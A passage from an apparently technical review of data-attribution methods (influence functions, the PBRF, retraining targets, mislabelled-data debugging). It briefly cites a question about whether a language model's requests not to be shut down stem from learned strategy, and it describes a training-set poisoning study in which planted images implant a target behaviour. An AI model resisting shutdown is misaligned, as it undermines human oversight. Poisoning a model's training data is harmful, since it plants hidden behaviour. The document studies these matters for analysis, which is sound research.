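Bae and colleagues designed the PBRF so that its first-order approximation would be the formula people were already using. For a change as small as deleting one example out of thousands, the two are almost guaranteed to agree closely. A correlation of 0.98 shows that the first-order approximation is good for changes this small and that the solver works, but not that the PBRF is useful.

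The agreement still rules out poor computation as the main reason influence functions fail to match retraining. To test whether they measure anything of wider interest, we need a local target that was not designed around them. Bae and colleagues tried one in an appendix, a version of further training without averaging over seeds. The table gives Pearson correlations with influence functions computed using the full Hessian.

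| Data | Warm-start retraining | Difference between two continued runs | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Digits | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Images of clothing | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Influence functions match the PBRF more closely than they match warm-start retraining. Subtracting the effect of extra training from the warm-start results accounts for between about half and nearly all of that improvement, so much of the apparent failure to match warm-start retraining came from unfinished training. Influence functions therefore track a local response defined without the Bregman term, though less closely than they track the PBRF.

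Wei and colleagues ran a much larger test of the same idea. They compared eight attribution methods with a target of further training averaged over 100 random seeds, using four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10, and SST-2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment. They removed one training example at a time, for a total of 100 from each tabular dataset and 50 from each of the other two. Further training a fine-tuned BERT model took about 1,000 GPU hours for SST-2 alone. They scored each method by its cosine similarity with the target, which is 1 when the two lists of scores are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated.

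The simplest methods compare the gradient of an example's loss with the gradient of the measurement and ignore curvature. Their similarities started among the highest of any method but fell with further training. DataInf, which uses a shortcut to approximate the inverse curvature, gave almost the same scores as plain gradient similarity and declined in the same way. Influence functions computed with standard solvers held steady or improved with further training, but they generally did not reach the simpler methods' peak similarity within the amount of training tested. On a dataset for predicting incomes, one of these influence functions overtook the gradient methods later in training.

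Gradient similarity starts with a high score largely by definition, because it is the first-order estimate for a single step of further training. The circularity objection therefore applies to short further training as well as to the PBRF. As training continues, the other examples begin to constrain some movements of the weights more than others, and a method that ignores curvature cannot predict this. The steady scores of influence functions over hundreds of passes are better evidence that the inverse Hessian reflects a real property of the model.

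All the methods did much worse on CIFAR-10 and SST-2. On SST-2, almost every example had an effect close to zero, and only one or two at either extreme had a substantial one, so a method that missed those few would get a low score. On CIFAR-10, the effects had a long tail on the positive side and hardly any on the negative side, and the gradient methods also reproduced this pattern poorly. Wei and colleagues say that their results leave "something to be desired", and they do not settle whether the methods approximate further training on these two datasets.

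Averaging over seeds brought the results of further training closer to the methods' scores in every case, and most of the improvement came from the first 10 or 20 seeds. Part of the disagreement in single-run comparisons, including those of Bae and colleagues, is therefore noise, even when both runs start from the same trained weights.

On the concrete and energy datasets, Wei and colleagues also compared the scores with the results of retraining from scratch and found them nearly uncorrelated. For these small networks, methods that use only the final model are informative about further training but not, in this test, about leave-one-out retraining. Noise may again be partly responsible, since Mlodozeniec and colleagues needed hundreds of seeds to detect the effects of single examples on the concrete dataset.

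The evidence so far only partly answers the circularity objection. Influence functions predict a generic local response in small networks, but they predict the effect of ordinary further training on a larger network far less accurately than their 0.98 correlation with the PBRF suggests.

### Several local responses

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that people often mistake a difference between targets for an error in estimation. They define a target by three choices, which together they call a specification:

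- The behaviour is the measurement whose change we want to explain, such as the loss on a test example.
- The intervention is what happens to the training example. It might be removal or a small increase in weight.
- The training process turns the intervention into a new model. It could be one gradient step, re-optimisation from the trained weights, or retraining from scratch.

The influence of an example is then the average difference in behaviour between the new model and the original. Two methods with different specifications can rank examples differently even when both are exactly right.

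To test this without interference from approximation error, Li and colleagues used logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. They trained it on 20,000 clothing images from the FashionMNIST dataset until the gradient was almost exactly zero. For each of 1,000 test images, they ranked 1,000 training images under different specifications, changing one choice at a time. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table also gives the share of the top 5% of images that two rankings have in common, which would be about 5% by chance.

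| Choice varied | Comparison | Kendall's τ | Shared top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and margin | 0.75 | 93% |
| Behaviour | Loss and score for the correct class | 0.41 | 79% |
| Intervention | Removal and very slight upweighting | 0.98 | 94% |
| Intervention | Removal and strong upweighting | 0.77 | 59% |
| Training process | One gradient step and five steps | 0.96 | 91% |
| Training process | One gradient step and re-optimisation | 0.04 | 38% |

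A τ of 0.04 means that one gradient step and re-optimisation put only about 52% of image pairs in the same order. They also agreed about 52% of the time on whether an image raised or lowered the loss. However, their highest-ranked images overlapped far more than chance would predict.

Full re-optimisation from the trained weights and a single gradient step are both local responses, but they differ greatly in this experiment. The objective has a single minimum, so re-optimisation leads to the same model as retraining from scratch, and the single gradient step differs from both. Random seeds and multiple minima therefore do not cause the difference.

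Curvature explains how this can happen. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and the measurement is equally sensitive to both. Example P has a gradient of 1 in the steep direction, and example Q has a gradient of 0.1 in the flat one. One gradient step gives P ten times the effect of Q. Re-optimisation divides each gradient by the curvature, which gives P an effect of 1 and Q an effect of 10, so Q now ranks above P.

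Koh and Liang had seen a case of this when they used logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, and every image of a 1 appeared to harm it. This happened because pixel values are never negative, so any two images have something in common. With the inverse Hessian, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful. Clothing images also consist of non-negative pixels, so the same effect may have contributed to the FashionMNIST result.

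For re-optimisation, the comparison uses a derivative with damping of 0.01 rather than a finite refit, so it measures how the model starts to respond to a small change in weight. Removing the damping probably wouldn't reduce the disagreement, because damping moves the response towards that of a single gradient step. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and found a τ of 0.06, so the result isn't limited to logistic regression.

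Their experiment helps explain the results of Wei and colleagues. As the number of steps grows, the effect of further training moves from that of a single step towards that of a fuller re-optimisation, and no single list of scores can match it at every number of steps.

### A different target or a bad estimate

Measuring estimation error requires comparing a method with a reference that has the same specification. Li and colleagues did this for a single gradient step and for re-optimisation. For the gradient step, they compared the first-order formula with the measured effect of taking the step. When the behaviour was the loss, the rankings agreed less as the learning rate rose from 0.01 to 1. Agreement stayed high when the behaviour was the model's score for a class, because in logistic regression that score is linear in the model's weights. For re-optimisation, they compared the inverse-Hessian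 formula with the model refitted after a finite change in the weight on training data, and agreement fell as the change grew.

By this standard, Bae and colleagues' results for ResNet-20 mainly show a difference between targets. The same estimates correlated at 0.02 with warm-start retraining and at 0.81 with the PBRF, so poor estimation cannot explain most of the failure. Wei and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 and SST-2 are harder to classify. Influence functions penalise distance from the trained weights and usually leave out the term for unfinished training, whereas ordinary further training has no such penalty and continues to improve an unfinished model. The low similarities could come from these differences, from crude Hessian approximations, or from both.

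A reference can also be misspecified without anyone noticing. In their CIFAR-10 network, Li and colleagues compared the effect of removing an example with the effect of giving it extra weight, reversing the sign of one so that the two should match. The rankings were almost unrelated, and the signs agreed for only 5% to 11% of examples, far below the 50% expected by chance. Unfinished training would produce this pattern. If re-optimising lowers the loss on a test image by about the same amount whether the example is removed or given extra weight, both effects have the same sign, and reversing one makes them disagree almost every time. Subtracting the effect of re-optimising on unchanged data, as further training does, would show whether this is the cause.

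## Contribution and sensitivity: the argument over which target deserves the name of attribution

When people say that a model does something because of a training example, they could mean the example's contribution, which is its effect during training, or the finished model's sensitivity, which is how the model would react if we perturbed the example now. Experiments can show that these two targets rank examples differently, but not which one people ought to mean.

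Wei and colleagues distinguished contribution from sensitivity for analysts who have only a model's final weights. Someone who can repeat the training can find out what an example contributed by retraining without it. These analysts can't "go back in time" to do that, so Wei and colleagues measure sensitivity instead, by training the model further. They add that people with more access can do more. Their argument concerns what an analyst can measure with limited access, and it leaves open whether sensitivity would be the better target for someone who could measure both.

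### The case for the local response

A stronger argument, which draws largely on Bae and colleagues, is that the local response is the right target even when retraining is possible. It rests on three claims: we care about the model we already have, retraining mostly measures other things, and practical uses need only a ranking of examples.

An auditor has to assess, or a developer has to repair, the model in hand. Retraining from scratch produces a different model, and averaging over seeds describes a population of them. But a replayed run also concerns the model in hand, and MAGIC can estimate its result without a separate run for every example. An interest in one particular model therefore doesn't favour the local response over the replayed run. A defender of the local response might answer that a replay can end far from the original weights, as in the twin-run experiment. However, every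 counterfactual describes some model other than the one in hand, including the PBRF, whose weights ordinary training might never reach.

One objection to retraining is that it mostly measures the effects of the random seed and extra optimisation. Bae and colleagues argue that, to the extent that extra training explains the mismatch between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining, influence functions are "arguably more useful". This is convincing for warm-start retraining of an unfinished model. It does not apply to retraining from scratch for the original number of steps, which involves no extra optimisation. Further training does involve extra optimisation, but subtracts its effect.

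Averaging over enough runs removes the effect of the seed, but it can take thousands of runs, as in *LoRIF*. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Prototype Language Models* that common attribution methods can confuse an example's effect with training noise, and they say that averaging over many runs takes too much compute to be practical. That is a good reason to estimate the result of retraining with less compute, but it doesn't make that result the wrong target. Noise also explains only part of the mismatch. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) found in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that influence fades over training time even when training is deterministic, and they regard this as a clear limit on what influence functions can predict.

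Bae and colleagues say that most practical uses, such as finding influential or mislabelled examples, do not rely on exact retraining. Their own tests on digits found no clear rank correlation between influence estimates and retraining from scratch, so they can't justify this by saying that the local response puts examples in the same order as retraining and only gets the sizes wrong. Their claim must therefore be that the local ranking is useful in its own right. It can be, if someone is going to inspect the highest-ranked examples and judge them individually. A ranking is not enough to decide whether removing some data would justify a new training run, or to satisfy a legal duty to delete a record. Koh and Liang also left open the effect of larger changes, such as how all the patients from one hospital affect a medical model.

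### The case against it

When we say that a model behaves in some way because of a training example, we are usually making a claim about the past, and the final weights may no longer show what happened. Similarly, builders need a wooden frame to construct a stone arch, but the finished arch stands without it.

A version of this objection appeared in a comment on *Influence functions*, a post on the online forum LessWrong explaining the method that Grosse and colleagues had recently applied to large language models. The post opens with a question the method might help answer: whether a model's requests not to be shut down come from having learned that this is generally a good strategy for pursuing a goal, or simply from training data containing many texts in which AIs make such requests. It then introduces the objective behind the PBRF as a repair for the original derivation, which fails for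 neural networks. The commenter asked why anyone should care about that objective, since to interpret a model we really want to know the result of leave-one-out retraining, and whether we could still say that the model relied on a particular training example.

A reply accepted that the local approximation loses information and would miss data that set off an abrupt change in training, and noted that Grosse and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. But it argued that we can still learn something by imagining a retraining that starts closer to the final model. It also cited their finding that, for small models, the most influential passages tended to share short strings of words with the text under study, while for larger models they were related by theme. We might therefore use the method to learn what kind of useful information a model extracts from data resembling the example.

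This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it replaces the claim the commenter asked about, "the model relied on this example", with a claim about what the model can learn from similar text. The question about shutdown requests is about where a behaviour came from. A local response might suggest documents to investigate, but it could not answer that question by itself.

Sensitivity can be measured for an example the model never trained on. Wei and colleagues note that an analyst could apply further training to new, unseen data. The influence formula needs only the gradient of the loss on a piece of text, so we can also score a document written after training ended. The score may be large even though the document contributed nothing to the model. Attribution ordinarily means contribution, and a sensitivity score is at most indirect evidence of that.

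### An example that the model fits perfectly

In the earlier two-weight model, the local response to removing the second example is zero, although retraining without it lowers the second weight from 1 to 0. Zero is correct as a measure of sensitivity, because slightly down-weighting the example would not change the trained model, but it is wrong as an explanation of why the model's second weight is 1.

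Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, found the same problem in larger networks. They trained classifiers on 10,000 photographs to distinguish frogs from aeroplanes, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled as aeroplanes. Networks trained without the zeros misclassified new handwritten zeros 47.5% of the time on average, close to chance. Networks trained with them classified every new zero as an aeroplane. The added images caused this behaviour, but influence functions ranked photographs of frogs as the most influential examples.

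The reason is the size of the gradients. For a two-class classifier trained with cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to the output has size 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The slope has size 0.4 when p is 0.6, but only 0.001 when p is 0.999. The handwritten zeros were easy to learn, and their losses were generally several orders of magnitude smaller than those of the photographs. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this a low-loss penalty. Methods that add up gradients from many stages of training did better, because they include stages before the networks had learned the zeros.

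Hammoudeh and Lowd correct for the penalty by dividing every gradient by its length. This improved a standard measure of how well the methods found the zeros by as much as 25-fold. The corrected scores help find such a group, but they no longer estimate how much the model would change if an example had less weight.

Leave-one-out retraining would probably have missed the zeros too, because with the other 149 still in the training set, the networks would almost certainly have learned the same rule.

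### Two identical copies

The simplest case of this problem has two copies of the example that determines the second weight. Retraining without one copy doesn't change the weights, which still end at (1, 1), because the other copy is enough. The local response is also zero. If we remove both copies, retraining ends at (1, 0). Removing one example at a time therefore gives neither copy any credit, although together they account for all of the second weight.

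Zero is the correct effect of deleting one record, but it is a poor account of what the copies contributed, and here retraining does no better than the local response. We can fix this by changing the intervention and retraining on many random halves of a larger dataset, as Ilyas and colleagues did to fit datamodels. A copy then matters only when the other is absent, which happens about half the time. Its average effect on the second weight is therefore 0.5, and the two copies share the credit equally.

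Replaying a training run can give identical copies of an example different scores, because the result depends on when each copy appears. Hammoudeh and Lowd treat these differences as a product of random batch order, since identical copies have the same influence in expectation. That view is natural for someone choosing data for future models. But in the training of a particular model, the difference is real, because one copy did more than the other to determine the final weights.

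### An example that later training overwrote

Overwriting sometimes leaves no detectable trace, as with the passages in Speck and Shepard's twin-run experiment. If the effect is really gone, retraining and the local response should both give about zero, which seems right for the finished model.

In other cases, an example still affects the final weights after later data overwrite what it taught. Suppose a model's single weight θ starts at −0.1. An early example with the loss ½(θ − 0.3)² appears once and, with a learning rate of 0.5, moves the weight to 0.1. All the later examples have the loss ¼(θ² − 1)², so they determine the size of the final weight but not its sign. Training from 0.1 ends at 1. Without the early example, training continues from −0.1 and ends at −1, so removing the example changes the final weight by −2.

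The local response has the opposite sign. At θ = 1, the gradient of the loss on the early example is 0.7 and the curvature of the later loss is 2, so the influence function predicts that reducing the example's weight by ε would raise θ by 0.35ε. This is correct as a measure of sensitivity, because the example pulls θ towards 0.3 and weakening it now would let θ rise. But the result does not show that θ is positive only because of this example.

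Averaging over seeds gives a third answer. If the starting weight is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the example changes the final sign only for starting weights between −0.3 and 0. These make up 15% of runs, so the average effect of removal is −0.3. This is the right figure for the training procedure, but in the run that produced this model, the effect was −2.

An example's influence can also change sign during training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied a small network that learned the properties of animals and plants, separating animals from plants first and mammals from birds later. The dog example helped the network learn about the sparrow early on, because both are animals, but was harmful while the network was learning to tell mammals from birds. Lee and colleagues confirmed this pattern by retraining without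 the dog and comparing the losses throughout training. They also removed examples for short periods and found that the effect was largest when the removal coincided with the peak in estimated influence. A single score for the final model, whether from retraining or a local response, would not show these changes.

### Data that set off an abrupt change

Lee and colleagues also explain why influence may peak when a model changes abruptly. They use a version of the influence function that considers a cloud of plausible weights around the current ones and measures how the losses on two examples vary together across it. During an abrupt change, the cloud contains two kinds of model, one from before the change and one from after it. If p is the share of the cloud belonging to the old kind, the covariance between the losses includes the term

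p(1 − p) d₁d₂

where d₁ and d₂ are the differences between the two kinds of model in their average loss on each example. If both differences are 1, the term is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A local response calculated at the final weights therefore misses most of the effect, as the LessWrong reply conceded. The same calculation at a model saved during the change would include it.

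Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested whether particular training data cause such a change. They studied induction heads, components of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text, an induction head makes B more likely when A appears again. These heads form quite suddenly during training. The researchers used influence functions to find the samples that most promoted induction heads in four small Pythia models. They then repeated the relevant part of training with the same seeds and data order, but ignored the gradients from up to 10% of the samples.

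Ignoring the influential samples delayed or suppressed the heads, while ignoring randomly chosen ones made almost no difference. But the heads eventually reached a similar strength either way. A replayed run would show a large effect if we measured their strength while they were forming, and a small effect if we measured it at the end. Both results would be right, since the samples affected when the heads formed much more than whether they formed.

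Chen and colleagues found that influential samples were spread evenly through the training they studied, and no small set acted as a trigger. Samples from earlier or later periods worked just as well when used in the critical period, and the heads continued to develop even when the researchers ignored 95% of the samples in that period. They conclude that the data have a cumulative effect and that the heads form once the model has trained on enough text. An ability that few training examples support might behave differently. If so, retraining without those examples would show that they were necessary, while a local response at the final weights might show no effect.

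### Stating the target first

Several papers from 2026 recommend defining the target before judging a method. Li and colleagues want researchers to state the behaviour, the intervention and the training process, because two methods that differ in any of these can disagree without either being inaccurate. Choi and colleagues follow this practice by naming the PBRF as the standard for their estimates.

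Stating which target a method estimates would prevent some confusion. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey, introduces the PBRF as a response to the poor performance of the original influence functions. The PBRF replaces retraining with a different target, the trained model's local response, but a reader might conclude that it makes the method better at predicting the result of retraining.

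*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* applies the target-first argument to systems that collect their own training data, such as those that learn from rewards for their actions. It argues that researchers should specify what they perturb, what happens to later data, and which outcome they measure. A perturbation can change which data come later in an adaptive system, but not when the dataset is fixed. For an adaptive system, we can therefore either replay the data it actually collected or let the altered system collect new data, which the paper calls recollection.

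The paper illustrates the difference with a system that chooses between two options in each of two rounds. In the first round it tries the worse option and receives no reward, which steers it towards the better one. If we weaken that experience but replay the same second round, the final system appears to improve. If we instead let the altered system make its own second choice, it explores less efficiently and ends up worse. The paper proves that the two effects can have opposite signs.

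It also proves that replays alone cannot always determine the effect under recollection, even with one for every possible sequence of later data, because they don't show how an altered system would change the data it collects. A replay of an adaptive system can therefore omit part of an example's contribution. The gap between the effects under replay and recollection shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided that the system keeps some chance of choosing either option.

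Defining a target does not show that it matters. Li and colleagues give an example of how easily we can find a target for an existing score. Some methods score a training input x by φ(q)·φ(x), the similarity between the model's internal representations of x and of a test input q. Suppose we hold φ fixed and let the output be w·φ(x), where w is a list of adjustable weights. One gradient step on the artificial loss −w·φ(x), with learning rate η, adds ηφ(x) to w. The output for q then rises by ηφ(q)·φ(x), so the similarity score matches this target exactly, up to the constant factor η.

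But the calculation ignores the label of x, so a mislabelled photograph would get the same score if its label were correct. The LessWrong commenter asked the same kind of question about the PBRF. To answer it, the PBRF's defenders have to show that the PBRF is useful for some purpose, not just define it exactly.

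## Debugging: finding a bad example and predicting the effect of a fix

Debugging is one of the most commonly cited uses of influence functions. A developer first has to find the mislabelled or harmful training examples, which requires only a ranking that puts them near the top. The developer may then want to predict the effect of a fix, which requires estimating the sign and size of that effect. The right target for this prediction is retraining from scratch if the developer plans to clean the data and train a new model, or the local response to a few more training steps if the plan is to patch the existing weights that way.

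A method's success at finding a bad example is little evidence that it can predict the effect of a fix. Suppose the 6 in the earlier data (1, 2 and 6) is a typing error for 3. Researchers often search for errors by computing each example's self-influence, which is the effect that removing the example has on its own loss.

| Data point | Loss | Self-influence (influence function) | Self-influence (retraining) |
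|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 4.50 | 3.00 | 5.63 |

All three columns rank the 6 first, so sorting by loss is enough to find the error. The effect of a fix is harder to predict. Removing the 6 moves the mean from 3 to 1.5, but the influence function predicts 2. Correcting the 6 to a 3 moves the mean to 2. To estimate this, we replace the removed example's gradient with the old gradient minus the new one, which gives 3 + 1/3 × (−3 − 0) = 2. This estimate is exact because changing a value, unlike deleting it, leaves the curvature the same.

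### Finding planted label errors

Bae and colleagues tested whether the PBRF can find wrong labels. They took a tenth of a standard set of handwritten digits, gave random labels to 10% of those images, and ranked the whole subset by self-influence. Inspecting the top 20% of the ranking would find more than 80% of the corrupted images, while inspecting the same number at random would find about 20%. Influence functions also did better than random inspection, as we would expect from their close agreement with the PBRF.

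Even with this ranking, at least half of the inspected images had correct labels, because corrupted images made up only 10% of the data. That is acceptable when a person checks each image, but deleting them all automatically would remove many good examples.

Wei and colleagues ran a similar test for further training. They chose examples to leave out one at a time, flipped the labels of 20% of them, and measured the effect of leaving out each during one further pass through the data. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped example scores higher than a randomly chosen unflipped one, so chance is 0.5. The AUC was 0.995 on sentences from SST-2, 0.758 on a credit dataset and 0.627 on an income dataset.

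On SST-2, the further-training target separated the flipped examples almost perfectly, although the attribution methods had matched it poorly. A target can therefore be very good at finding errors even when the available estimates of it are inaccurate.

Neither test compared its scores with a ranking by loss, the simplest alternative, so neither shows that influence adds anything to it. Both groups also consider such tests an indirect way to judge attribution methods. Wei and colleagues call detecting mislabelled examples a "proxy task", and Bae and colleagues complain that indirect signals make it hard to improve an estimator. Both groups proposed their targets partly to provide a better standard for evaluating attribution methods.

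### Removing the suspects and retraining

Li and colleagues also removed the suspected examples and trained again. They first trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, 20% of which they had given wrong labels. They ranked these images by how much each appeared to harm the model's performance on a separate reference set of 5,000 images with verified labels.

The study compared gradient similarity, an influence function, and TracIn. TracIn adds up gradient similarities computed at weights saved at intervals during training, so it uses part of the training history. The study combined each method with three measurements on the reference images: the loss, the score for the correct class, and the margin.

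The table shows how many of the 4,500 highest-ranked images were mislabeled, and how test accuracy changed when Li and colleagues removed those images and retrained from scratch.

| Method | Measurement | Wrong labels in top 10% | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Loss | 51% | +0.62 |
| Gradient similarity | Correct-class score | 39% | −0.45 |
| Gradient similarity | Margin | 51% | +0.24 |
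| TracIn | Loss | 54% | +1.06 |
| TracIn | Correct-class score | 83% | +3.20 |
| TracIn | Margin | 70% | +2.23 |
| Influence function | Loss | 65% | +1.40 |
| Influence function | Correct-class score | 49% | +0.11 |
| Influence function | Margin | 78% | +2.21 |
| Similarity of representations | None | 22% | −2.70 |
| Random choice | None | 20% | −1.67 |

The best combination, TracIn with the correct-class score, raised accuracy by 3.20 points. The choice of measurement mattered about as much as the choice of method, and no measurement was best for all three methods.

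This experiment uses retraining to check a ranking that came from the final weights or from saved checkpoints. It doesn't test whether the scores predicted the size of the gain. A simpler explanation for the gains is that removing a batch of mostly wrong labels helps, however the developer found them. Across the nine combinations, the accuracy gain and the share of wrong labels have a rank correlation of 0.97.

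The results for smaller removals are harder to interpret. When Li and colleagues removed only the top 1% of images, accuracy fell for every method, even though up to 99.5% of the removed images had wrong labels. They suggest that such a small set is an unstable sample from the extreme end of the ranking. But removing 1% at random lowered accuracy by 2.58 points, more than removing 10% at random did, so something other than the choice of images probably lowered accuracy. Random removal is therefore a better baseline than the original model, and at 1% every method did better than it. These results come from only one retraining run for each of three seeds.

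### Does finding bad labels favour the local response?

Scores based on the local response find real errors, but this may not show that the local response is the right target. The evidence suggests that many kinds of score can find mislabelled examples because such examples are unusual, although some scores fail.

Self-influence shows why so many different scores succeed. For an influence function it equals

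(1/N) ∇L(z, θ̂)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

which is the squared length of the example's gradient, with flat directions counting for more. The gradient is large when the model disagrees with the label. Any score that grows with this disagreement will tend to put wrong labels near the top, whatever counterfactual it estimates.

Li and colleagues' experiments with similarity scores also suggest that a simple measure of label error accounts for a good part of the success in finding wrong labels. Similarity between the model's representations, which does not use the label, found wrong labels at close to the rate of random choice. Multiplying it by a term for the model's error on the given label raised the share of wrong labels in the top 10% from 22% to 43%. Adding information about the reference images instead made almost no difference. The better influence methods still found many more wrong labels,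 but Li and colleagues did not test a ranking by loss alone, so we can't tell how much of the remaining advantage is due to influence.

The comparison between methods gives limited support to the local response. With the loss as the measurement, the influence function beat gradient similarity in the main experiment, so accounting for curvature seems to have helped. But its advantage was smaller for ResNet-50, a larger network, and disappeared for two other image classifiers, VGG-19 and MobileNetV2. The influence function's best average precision on these three networks was 0.42, 0.31 and 0.24 respectively, compared with 0.20 by chance. TracIn with the correct-class score reached 0.75, 0.80 and 0.65.

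A likely reason is that networks eventually learn the wrong labels. The local response then misses these examples because of the low-loss penalty, as it missed the handwritten zeros in Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiment. TracIn also includes gradients from before the model learned the wrong labels. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 40 passes through the data and the three other networks for 100, which fits this explanation, although the networks also differed in other ways.

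Retraining without a mislabeled example could still reveal the error. If the model no longer sees the wrong label, it will probably predict the right one, and the loss on the wrong label will rise sharply. None of these tests shows that the local response is the better target for finding errors. That would require cases where the two targets rank examples differently and the local ranking finds more errors. The tests do support using local scores to decide which examples to inspect first, particularly when retraining for every example would take too much compute.

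### Why predictions fade as training continues

A developer who patches the existing weights needs to know how long a local prediction remains accurate. Schioppa and colleagues approached this by examining five assumptions behind influence methods:

- **The final weights are a single function of the example's weight.** Influence functions usually get this from convexity. Schioppa and colleagues prove that a convex loss isn't necessary. If the Hessian has an inverse, each stationary point of the original loss has a nearby counterpart for the slightly changed loss.
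- **The Hessian has an inverse.** When it doesn't, they hold the weights fixed in the flat directions and use only directions with substantial curvature.
- **The path of training doesn't matter.** This is a problem because retraining may never reach the nearby stationary point. They address it by following the path step by step.
- **The effects of separate steps simply add up.** TracIn relies on this. They add the missing term, which carries the effect of earlier steps forward, as in unrolled differentiation.
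- **A straight line describes the change in the weights.** They found no general remedy when this assumption fails.

The last assumption becomes less accurate with time because two runs with slightly different losses can drift apart. For a change of size ε in the weight of an example, Schioppa and colleagues prove that the distance between the two sets of weights after T steps is at most

C ε S (1 + e^(2AS))

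where S is the sum of the learning rates over all T steps. C measures how much the change alters the gradient, and A limits how quickly the gradient can vary as the weights move. Suppose that A is 50 and the learning rate is 0.00001. After 1,000 steps S is 0.01, and after 5,000 steps it is 0.05. Five times as much training makes the bound about 200 times larger.

For any fixed number of steps, the bound is proportional to ε, so a linear approximation remains accurate for small enough changes. But a change that was small enough after ten steps may be far too large after a thousand. Because the bound gives only the worst case, Schioppa and colleagues measured the drift directly in a BERT model fine-tuned on SST-2 and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and found that it did grow roughly exponentially.

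To see how reducing one training example's influence affects predictions, they continued training from saved weights while subtracting a hundredth of that example's loss at every step. They compared the result with an unmodified run that used the same batches in the same order. They ran 25 trials for BERT and nine for ResNet, each covering 32 training examples and 16 test examples.

For BERT, the correlation between influence scores and actual changes in loss was high after a few training steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. For ResNet, the TracIn correlation peaked at only about 0.3 and declined more slowly. The scores also became less predictive for the language model T5 and for a transformer image classifier. Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence methods can predict the effect of only a limited number of further training steps, and that it is a mistake to judge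 them by retraining from scratch.

The loss of accuracy that Schioppa and colleagues found does not occur with every method and kind of training. MAGIC later predicted the results of complete replayed runs accurately, once its developers had made training smooth. Wei and colleagues also found that influence functions stayed accurate over hundreds of further passes for some small networks when they averaged the outcomes over 100 seeds. Averaging removes some of the differences between runs, and Schioppa and colleagues did not average over runs for each removal. Their result is still a serious warning for a developer who patches one model once, because they get only a single run.

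### Correcting an error with a few more steps

Schioppa and colleagues then used influence scores to correct misclassifications, keeping the fine-tuning short enough to stay within this limit. For a test example the model had misclassified, they found the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong prediction. They relabeled these with the test example's correct label and fine-tuned the model on them alongside ordinary data for up to 50 steps. In a second version, they kept the original labels and gave extra weight to the 50 training examples that most opposed the wrong prediction.

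For BERT, both versions corrected many more errors than relabelling randomly chosen examples of the wrongly predicted class. For ResNet, relabelling the supporting examples increased the success rate by an average of only 2% and reduced the number of steps by 6%. Giving weight to opposing examples didn't work, partly because only 54% of them had the desired label.

These results show that influence scores can help choose data for a patch, but not that the chosen examples caused the error. The two datasets were mostly clean, so relabelling usually replaced a correct label with a false one. A new model trained on the relabelled data might be worse than one trained on the original labels.

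A smaller test came closer to real debugging. In a noisy collection of comments labelled as toxic or not, Schioppa and colleagues found 14 misclassified test comments that each had a high-scoring training comment with an apparently wrong label. For example, the model had classified "Agreed. This is dumb." as toxic, and the training comment "Yeah i no it sucks." was labelled toxic too. Fine-tuning on the corrected training comment fixed the prediction after three steps on average, compared with 5.1 when they shuffled the pairs so that each test comment got another's training comment. The matched corrections also left more of the other predictions unchanged (98.1% compared with 96.3%). Fourteen hand-picked pairs are weak evidence for the method in general, but the test did measure the effect of fine-tuning the trained model, which is what the method aims to predict.

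A patch this short also takes little compute to check. The developer can take the steps, see whether the error is gone, and restore the old weights if the patch causes damage. Local scores are therefore more useful for choosing which examples to try than for predicting their exact effects.

### Rewriting influential examples

Removing influential examples often has surprisingly little effect on language models. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether this was because influence functions had chosen the wrong examples or because removal was the wrong repair. They studied the fine-tuning of four language models with one to seven billion weights, and looked mainly at abstention, declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

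They used influence functions to rank the fine-tuning examples by their effect on the probability of suitable abstentions on 300 questions. They took 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking, giving one group that supposedly encouraged abstention and one that supposedly discouraged it. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers. After each change, they repeated the fine-tuning from the same base model with the data in the same order.

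Deleting the examples or giving them extra weight had small, unstable effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Other weights did not produce a consistent pattern. Rewriting the examples worked much better. Replacing their answers with abstentions made the models abstain more often on unanswerable questions, and replacing their answers with attempts to answer made the models abstain less often. Both effects were substantially larger and more persistent than those of rewriting randomly chosen examples.

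Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to what each repair can change. Deleting an example or giving it extra weight only changes how strongly the model learns from it, whereas rewriting the answer changes what the model learns. Suppose the original answer pushes the model away from abstention with a strength of 0.1, and a rewritten answer would push it towards abstention with a strength of 1. Deletion changes the total push by 0.1 and rewriting by 1.1. When they recalculated the influence scores with abstentions as the answers, the scores rose sharply, and those of examples that had discouraged abstention changed sign.

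Many of the examples chosen by influence scores also had room for improvement, because they paired an unanswerable question with an original answer that did not abstain. For comparison, Luo and colleagues selected examples by how strongly the model's internal representations marked them as unanswerable. Rewriting these examples to encourage answering worked about as well as rewriting those chosen by influence scores, but rewriting them to encourage abstention worked much less well, probably because many already contained abstentions.

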